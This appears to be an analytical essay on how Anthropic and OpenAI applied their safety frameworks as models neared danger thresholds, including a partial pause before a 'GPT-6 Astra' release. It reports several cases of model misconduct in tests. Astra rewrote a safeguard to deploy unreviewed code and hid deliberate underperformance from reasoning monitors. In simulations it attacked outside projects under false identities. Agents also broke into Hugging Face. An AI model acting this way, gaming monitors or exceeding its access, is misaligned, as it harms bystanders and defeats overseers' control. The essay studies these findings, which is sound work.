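More dangerous models need better safeguards, but in these cases the company had not determined how dangerous its model was. A jailbreak available on one day in ten might have mattered little if Opus 4 had been barely past the threshold, but one day might have been enough to cause serious harm if it had been far past. Anthropic tried to limit this uncertainty by checking that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards, as its policy required, and it was confident that Opus 4 was well below that level. But it also described its work on the threats that define ASL-4 as preliminary, so this upper limit was less certain than it sounds.

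Defenders can reply that a same-day release shows good preparation. Anthropic treated the start of the grey zone as C and arranged for S to fall no later than the launch. This defence works for the public release but doesn't cover the time before it. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training, but in its account of the release decision it did not say when one of them first came too close to the threshold to clear. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether staff trained or used a model that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready.

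Precautionary safeguards can also be temporary. Anthropic reserved the right to switch off its ASL-3 protections if further study showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. This is reasonable, since the safeguards can block harmless biology work, and a company that could never reverse a precaution would be slower to take one. But both companies have kept the higher level for later models. By 2026 Anthropic was treating its latest models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons.

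### When the tests run out

Many of the biology tests had stopped being useful by the time of these decisions. Anthropic used a set of virology questions and set its threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded that threshold, so the result for Opus 4 added little. Epoch AI found the same pattern across the published tests. As models improve, the tests stop being able to rule out danger before anyone has a test that can confirm it.

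Anthropic had funded longer studies of practical laboratory skill, but even those might overstate the danger if the researchers provided a well-equipped laboratory that a terrorist would struggle to get. They might also understate it if the studies lasted a few weeks when a real attempt might take a year.

Anthropic brought in more outside expertise for the next level up, ASL-4. A later system card lists a virology trial and red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both aimed at that level. But the findings still need interpretation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are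 compatible, because a model could speed up a capable team's work on a known weapon without helping it to invent a new one. But experts have to judge where the line between these two kinds of help falls, and the CB-2 finding depends on that judgment.

The AI research threshold is harder still to assess because it concerns whether a model can do a job. Anthropic's February 2026 finding on Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on subjective assessments. Suppose Alder asks twelve of its researchers whether its model could replace a junior colleague. Nine say no, two say it could with better tools, and one says it already has. A test usually has a preset pass mark. Unless Alder also decided in advance how many yeses would meet the threshold, its executives can read the result either way.

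Staff are in some ways the best people to ask, since they use the model every day and know its weaknesses. But their employer would bear the burden if the answer were yes, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models lack dangerous abilities suggests that this matters. Anthropic's handling of doubt was uncomfortably different in the two fields. In biology, doubt was enough to move Opus 4 up, but in AI research Anthropic had growing doubts about Opus 4.6 and still concluded that it was below the threshold. Both decisions may have been correct, but the second is much harder for an outsider to check. It would help if Anthropic published the question it asked staff and the spread of their answers, and let outsiders with the same access answer it too.

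Anthropic has since put less weight on thresholds of this kind. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model was the first Anthropic assessed under its February 2026 policy, which moved the emphasis from whether a model has crossed a threshold to an overall assessment of risk. This is more honest when nobody can say exactly where the threshold is. It also makes it harder to tell when a model should have moved up a level, because a general assessment is harder for readers to check than a score with a published threshold.

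### How the cases do on the four tests

Both companies wrote their standards before they moved up a level. Anthropic described ASL-3 in its first policy, twenty months before it activated the level. OpenAI published its 2025 framework three months before it released ChatGPT agent and ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex. The standards were weaker on specificity. Anthropic listed seven things it had to show about misuse, including red-teaming and quick repairs, and it could conceivably have failed some of them. OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is harder to fail.

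The developers do worse on leaving the standard alone. Anthropic, like Birch, amended its ASL-3 security rules in the month it had to meet them. OpenAI's earlier framework had allowed release only if safeguards brought a model's score down to medium, and the April 2025 version replaced this with the looser wording. Anthropic did better on protections against misuse, where it behaved much more like Alder. It had been running attacks on its classifiers since the previous year, and it fixed the real faults that the attackers found. The 2026 findings on CB-1 and CB-2 came from assessments under a policy that was only months old.

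Neither company passes the test of independent judgement, because Anthropic's executives and OpenAI's advisory group decided what the test results meant and whether the safeguards were enough. Outsiders still did a lot of the work. Deloitte and SecureBio tested the models, security auditors suggested important improvements to Anthropic's controls, and members of the public attacked the classifiers for money. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the newsletter Transformer as saying that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". When Anthropic launched Opus 4, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the United States had no binding regulations on frontier AI and that these safety plans remained voluntary.

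Neither company reported a delay in its account of these decisions, and OpenAI's first High designation in cybersecurity also came with a launch. But as with Alder, the companies may have spent the time and money earlier. Anthropic had to pay for security staff, extra controls and the added computing needed to run the classifiers, and OpenAI described more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks before ChatGPT agent. These efforts are evidence that the companies prepared, but they don't show what either would have done if its safeguards had been six months late.

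## OpenAI's Critical level and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to keep training a model that reaches High if its security is good enough, but requires it to halt if a model reaches Critical. OpenAI had to decide what that requirement meant in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model 27 days later. This is the closest thing so far to a test of a level whose text requires a halt.

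### What the clause required

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI feared that such a model could let one person hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

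Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

OpenAI didn't define "further development". The phrase could mean only more training of the model that crossed the threshold, or it could also cover that model's successors and any experiments that use it. On the narrow reading, a company could stop work on one model and start training a stronger one.

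The word "specified" matters more. In the matching clauses for biology and AI self-improvement, OpenAI has to specify safeguards. In cybersecurity it has to specify only "standards" for them, though this may just be careless drafting. Either way, OpenAI could meet the condition by writing a document, before putting any safeguards in place.

Other parts of the framework close this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and extra safeguards for models OpenAI expects to reach Critical. Specifying a standard would therefore end the halt, but OpenAI couldn't resume work until the safeguards existed. OpenAI could still write the standard to fit the safeguards it was able to build, and its leadership would decide whether they were sufficient.

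In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet set a Critical standard. It listed security controls and example safeguards for High only, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The halt was a backstop that would apply only if a model reached Critical before OpenAI had set the standard.

### Twenty-seven days

OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August, the day after staff concluded from a few days of internal test results and expert opinion that they could not rule out Critical. OpenAI acted on this uncertainty without waiting for proof, as it had with High in biology.

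OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. Development that met the requirements could continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) read the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development of a Critical model while it worked out further protections. On that reading, OpenAI did only part of what it had promised.

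In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the framework had already guided it through "other capability transitions", such as the approach to High in biology in June 2025, and that it was "applying the same principle here". But only the framework's rule for Critical includes a halt. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after warning that High was near, and Astra 27 days after warning that Astra might be at Critical.

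Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing some of the work but would eventually release Astra. The company never suggested that it might abandon the model.

By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Some of the slowdown came from a separate incident in July, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack.

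| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 August | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that missed the new security requirements |
| 18 August | 11 | Had some Astra work running, many workloads still paused and its largest training run on hold |
| 28 August | 21 | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | 25 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
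| 3 September | 27 | Began the release, with advanced cyber abilities restricted |

The length of the pause depends on which date counts as the day Astra reached the Critical level. If it was 7 August, OpenAI restarted the large run 21 days later and released the model after 27, and it never paused work that already met the new rules. If it was 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the level, there was hardly any pause, because OpenAI approved the safeguards in the same post. It had restarted the large run four days earlier and was by then holding back only some smaller experimental runs.

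The earlier date is fairer to use because OpenAI chose to act on it. But this means that nearly all the delays caused by the Critical level came while OpenAI was still unsure whether the model belonged there.

OpenAI withheld some of Astra's abilities from the public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, for most users, the model would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits. A small group of testers had access to its full abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US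 government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them.

### Whether Astra had crossed the threshold

The most direct evidence came from long, supervised attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to break in. They could step in for safety but not offer ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. They asked it to try again on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

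An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A company that wanted to stay below Critical could have argued that this evidence didn't meet the threshold. The threshold concerns hardened targets, and the first of its two definitions requires success against "many" of them, while OpenAI's experts had tested a browser and an operating system. They also had to exclude some high scores. Astra got 100% on one public set of exploit tasks, but it solved at least one task by recalling a published flaw other than the one it was supposed to use. OpenAI built a new set from newer flaws, and during those tests the model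 found and used two zero-days.

OpenAI still chose the higher level, which counts in its favour given the pressure to clear models that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. That pressure had probably eased by 1 September, though. OpenAI announced the designation together with its approval of the safeguards, so calling the model Critical no longer delayed anything important. The harder decision came on 7 August, when the safeguards weren't ready.

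### The evidence that the safeguards worked

OpenAI had to guard against a criminal using Astra to attack someone and against Astra attacking someone without being asked. The second danger could arise inside the company before any release.

For the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the comparison somewhat overstates it. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's methods.

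As Forlini pointed out, 91.5% also means that Astra complied with 8.5% of the requests. That figure is for the model alone. In public use, classifiers also check for cyber abuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI adapted the kind of task that had led to the Hugging Face attack, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI chose the hardest of these exercises and put another copy of the text in a nearby system that was easier to break into but off-limits to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits system in 56% of tests (55.4% according to the system card). Astra never attacked it. It retrieved the text by legitimate means in 1.3% of tests and failed in the rest.

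Failing honestly is the desired behaviour here, but the test used only two planted services, and OpenAI added a note to the system card on 9 September warning that an absence of failures does not establish reliable behaviour elsewhere. Astra did fail in other tests. When it met a barrier such as a denied login in a simulated office task, it looked for a way round in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra did something seriously objectionable 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted an emergency change deployed from unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that blocked this and tried again.

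OpenAI also spent heavily on monitoring. Before August, it had not monitored all of its training and testing that involved tools. For Astra, it monitored every use with tools, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. When the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

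### What weakened the evidence

The monitors rely partly on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra wrote shorter reasoning, left out more of the incriminating parts, and was much better at controlling what the reasoning contained. When testers told it to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, the monitor that read its reasoning usually failed to catch it.

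Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better at catching sabotage. But they were poor at catching deliberate underperformance, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This is a problem for any system of graduated levels, because a model's level depends on the capabilities it demonstrates. OpenAI placed Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Nobody reported that Astra had held back in those tests of its own accord, but to be confident that it hadn't, OpenAI now relies less on the monitors and more on the belief that Astra is well behaved.

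OpenAI said it regarded Astra's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. It was confident in the release because Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this evidence is weakened by the possibility that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days with the model, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

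The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how Astra would behave when it was stuck on a simulated hacking exercise and appeared to have been given internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects unrelated to the exercise. It invented false identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting harmful code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs. The institute did not know how far the results would apply to real systems, because everything was simulated and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning.

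OpenAI had these findings before the release and included them in its system card. On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A simulation doesn't show what the released product would do to real systems, but this result makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model yet. OpenAI's planted-prize test presented a similar temptation, but Astra did better than earlier models in that test.

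OpenAI also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This sounds like another conditional pause, but OpenAI didn't say what the limit was.

### Who approved the release

OpenAI itself decided, through its usual procedure, that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Its leadership made the decision after an internal report on the safeguards and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints. The board could have reversed the decision.

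Several outside bodies tested the model, but none was responsible for deciding whether the safeguards were good enough. UK AISI did not have time to complete its more realistic monitoring tests, and made no overall claim about how well Astra could be monitored. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and industry did not yet know how long such a review would take or who would carry it out.

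### A pause that worked, or one more upgrade

Defenders of safety levels can cite much of what OpenAI did. It announced its doubts within a day, stopped the work it couldn't secure, and delayed its largest training run by another three weeks. It wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By the end of August it had protections it had lacked in July, including monitoring of every Astra task that used tools and an alignment test that new versions had to pass before staff could use them widely. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

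There is also a sensible argument for a partial halt. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards held. A complete halt would have stopped that work, which is why the 2023 framework had exempted safety research. Sorting the work by how secure it was and moving the safety work first seems better than shutting everything down.

Critics can accept all of this and still say that OpenAI treated Critical, its top level, like High, the level below. On 7 August it was already testing safeguards to make them "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". The protections it chose for the public release, such as refusals, monitoring, and wider access for trusted users, were stronger versions of ones it had listed for High in 2025. OpenAI was always deciding which safeguards to add, and its announcements described no result that would have made it keep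 the model off the market.

The order of events is worse for OpenAI. It first described a critical level in cybersecurity in December 2023, and it had almost 16 months after April 2025 to write the standard for ending a halt. Christiano had hoped that the threat of a pause would push companies to prepare early. But OpenAI says it "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it set out what a Critical model's safeguards had to cover in the same post where it found Astra's sufficient.

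A standard written under those conditions could still be a good one. OpenAI knew more about Astra in August 2026 than it could have in 2025, and it had just learned a lot about how its own agents escape. But a company that writes the standard while holding back a finished model will find it hard to require something it can't build in a few weeks. The critics' account therefore fits the Critical level better as a rule, since the halt was partial and OpenAI could end it by its own efforts. In this case the level worked as a short conditional pause followed by an upgrade.

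It is less clear how much of the delay the Critical level caused. Earlier in the week of the first announcement, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. Yet OpenAI had told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The Critical level most clearly led to the rules that OpenAI applied because Astra might be Critical, such as the strictest security for all its workloads and monitoring whenever it used tools. The attack alone might have led to most of the rest.

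### Astra and the four tests

OpenAI had defined the Critical ability well before Astra reached it, but had not written the standard for the safeguards. That standard is the part of the first test that matters for a halt, so OpenAI fails the test. The failure is clearer than at High, where OpenAI had at least published a list of security controls.

The second test is whether the developer left the standard alone as the crossing neared. OpenAI had no Critical standard to weaken, and it acted under the existing text, though it announced on 18 August that it would change the framework later. It interpreted "halt further development" as a pause for whatever work did not meet the new security requirements. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI never used the word "halt" or said when it considered the clause to have taken effect or been satisfied. One could argue that it satisfied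 the clause on 7 August by listing stricter controls, which would mean the halt began and ended that day. Anthropic's staff had a similar disagreement over what ASL-3 security required, and Anthropic could also make its rule easier to meet without editing it.

OpenAI did no better on independent judgement than it had at High. It deserves some credit for publishing outsiders' unwelcome findings alongside its own. Apollo declined to treat its own results as reassurance, and UK AISI watched the model attack bystanders in a simulation. OpenAI withheld part of its internal report on the safeguards because that material could help attackers.

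Neither company clearly passed the fourth test when it moved up to the middle levels, but OpenAI comes much closer with Astra. It stopped work at least partly because of a dated finding, and lost time that it would presumably have preferred to keep. That lost time would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had restarted by meeting a standard it had published before it stopped. Without knowing when OpenAI originally planned to release Astra, nobody outside the company can work out how many weeks the Critical level delayed it.

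## How companies changed the rules as the higher levels came near

A company whose model is nearing a threshold can rewrite the requirement, as Alder's executives did, instead of upgrading, pausing or stopping. Anthropic amended its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Some of these changes fixed mistakes or gave outsiders more influence. Others removed or narrowed a requirement shortly before the company would have had to meet it.

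### Anthropic's amendments before ASL-3

The first changes came in October 2024, after Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin in the 2023 policy, because it had no method for predicting the margin with confidence. The new version of the policy asked for informal estimates instead.

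Anthropic also dropped its 2023 requirement for ASL-3 safeguards on any model that could copy itself and keep itself running. From October 2024, that ability only led to more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first described didn't call for ASL-3.

These reasons are believable, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself. The three-day delay endangered nobody. But Anthropic chose to test less often, even though a company that can't predict its safety margin has a reason to test more often.

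The next amendment, on 31 March 2025, ended the 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it adopted stronger safeguards. It said that thresholds don't naturally come in groups, so defining a whole level at once added needless complexity.

This argument has some merit, since a model might be close to a dangerous ability in AI research and nowhere near one in biology. In the same version, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and split its AI research threshold in two. It had therefore done much of what it had promised. But the old promise had a deadline and required a result that outsiders could ask to see, whereas a company can reconsider a list without changing it. The deadline was also close, because 52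 days later Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic recorded the dropped promise in the policy's changelog, but the note on its public updates page mentions only the replacement commitment.

On 14 May, eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

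Anthropic gave a reason for each danger that ASL-3 addressed. For biological weapons, it worried that many people would get an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For AI research, it mainly worried that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

The argument about sabotage is sound, but the argument about biology is weaker. If a single thief published the weights, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Karnofsky's account of how staff disagreed over this standard also suggests a practical motive. The amendment appears to have settled that disagreement by adopting the interpretation Anthropic could meet.

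### Exceptions for careless rivals

The companies also gave themselves more room to respond to competitors. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a much broader exception than the emergency clause of 2023. The exception, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another frontier developer put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge how large the overall risk was and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

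OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

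OpenAI's reasoning for relaxing safeguards when a rival lacks them works best for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model mostly hinders biologists doing legitimate work. The reasoning works badly for dangers that come from the model itself. If two companies run poorly contained agents, the danger is greater than if one does, because either company's agents could cause an accident. OpenAI's conditions would rule out some of these cases if it applied them strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

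| Policy | What a rival must do first | What the company may then do | What it owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially, if AI would help in the defence | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
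| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Nothing | Continue, outside two stated situations | Publish its reasoning about the risk |

### What version 3.0 replaced

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It replaced the commitment with a set of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a set of recommendations the whole industry would have to follow to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

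Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most clearly at the threshold for novel weapons, where a model could significantly help an expert team cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that the developer argue convincingly that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to do catastrophic harm by stealing its weights. It thought this would probably need security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers about them.

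So the threshold is now an upgrade point that Anthropic may cross even if its upgraded safeguards fall short of its own account of what safety requires. Under the earlier policy, it at least had to conclude that its safeguards were adequate. The new arrangement is more candid, and readers can measure the shortfall by comparing the two columns.

Anthropic retained a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It would then delay until its own protections were at least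 as good as theirs.

These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also depend on a narrow definition of "highly capable", which for now refers only to AI research. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not speed up AI research that much would not trigger either delay.

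The lead condition also changes the arithmetic of a pause. Under the earlier rule, a halt lasted from the crossing (C) to the approval of the safeguards (S). A halt under the new rule can also end at L, the date on which the company stops believing that it has a significant lead:

max(0, min(S, L) − C)

Suppose Alder's model crosses the threshold in month 4, a competitor catches up in month 7, and Alder's safeguards will be ready in month 12. If Alder resumes work when the competitor catches up, it halts for three months instead of eight. Competitors keep working while Alder waits, so the longer the safeguards take, the less likely the halt is to last until they are ready.

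Other parts of version 3.0 were stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. If its case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In April, version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

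Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. Anthropic promised a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for one. METR has nevertheless reviewed Anthropic's analysis. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

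Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it called "public goals" rather than hard commitments. It said it would try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it, which is the right rule for telling a correction from a retreat. One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This was useful progress, since the company had expressed only moderate confidence in meeting the goal. But if Anthropic had missed it, the company would only have had to report the failure.

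### Competition, broken promises and trust

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, in a remark that Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". An Anthropic board member contrasted the new policy with being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison makes the old policy sound more binding than it was, because Anthropic's board could change it.

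Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the rest go on without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A responsible company's pause could therefore make the world less safe.

Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on how the others respond. Suppose Alder's work adds 2 percentage points to this year's chance of a catastrophe, and Birch's adds 5. If Alder halts, its 2 points disappear, so the world becomes less safe only if the halt pushes Birch's contribution above 7. That might happen if Birch no longer has a careful competitor to keep up with or safety research to borrow. Anthropic gave no estimate of this effect, and it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". A pause could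 also reduce the risk from other companies, since GovAI thought a pause by Anthropic might have prompted others to act.

Karnofsky's case for the change relied less on competition than on his view that ambitious, achievable goals work better than specific commitments. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's own review of the policy found mixed results. The policy had led to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks of their own. But people still disagreed about how dangerous any particular model was, especially in biology, and governments had moved slowly.

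Anthropic had hoped to show others where the danger began. If outsiders don't agree that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that halts unilaterally can't expect them to follow.

Mowshowitz accepted some of this but still thought Anthropic had broken important promises. He wrote that people had relied on them, and that breaking them would make it harder for laboratories to reach agreements with each other or with governments. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, which he considered much better than quietly editing the policy just before a release. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its commitments. But he thought a promise that depended on competitors should have been worded that way from the start. A conditional promise would have given competitors a reason to join, and Anthropic could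 have kept it.

He also pointed out that the exception had grown much wider. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its requirements only if a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first. He therefore agreed with a commenter called aysja that it would be misleading to present the change as the natural growth of a "living document".

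Habryka, who had predicted in 2023 that the policy would never stop Anthropic, thought both sides were right. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" for a company with Anthropic's aims and thought Anthropic should never have published it. He therefore believed that the company was right to abandon the policy, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking its word. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of the policy. He thought a company that stopped because it had "accidentally promised some dumb things" would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

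In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated means of pausing. This is consistent with its reasons for dropping the unilateral pause, because a halt that covers every competitor keeps the least careful one from determining how fast the others develop AI. But companies that agree to pause together have to trust one another, and competitors that saw Anthropic drop one promise have less reason to rely on its next. A law with inspections would depend much less on trust.

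Critics also doubt that Anthropic is merely responding to a race. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included version 3.0, the company's $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei responded by pointing to sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its strict biology filters, its delay of the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these sacrifices were substantial.

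Anthropic calls its wider strategy a race to the top, in which a leading company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying among the leaders also pushes everyone else to go faster. By his account, Amodei concedes that a company can pursue this strategy from second place. If that is true, a company that paused and fell slightly behind would keep much of its influence, which weakens the argument against pausing while others continue.

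### The rules in force in December 2026

Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, appears to be Anthropic's current policy. The company was still completing and archiving goals under it in October, and in November it made a formal finding about one of the policy's thresholds.

Anthropic has kept changing its thresholds. On 26 May it revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording followed the danger more closely. Two weeks later it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the change, but the timing is still a reason to check whether the model would have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

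Anthropic revised its AI research threshold twice. The original test was whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. "Progress" could have meant the productivity of researchers or the overall growth of AI's abilities, and in April Anthropic chose the second meaning. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

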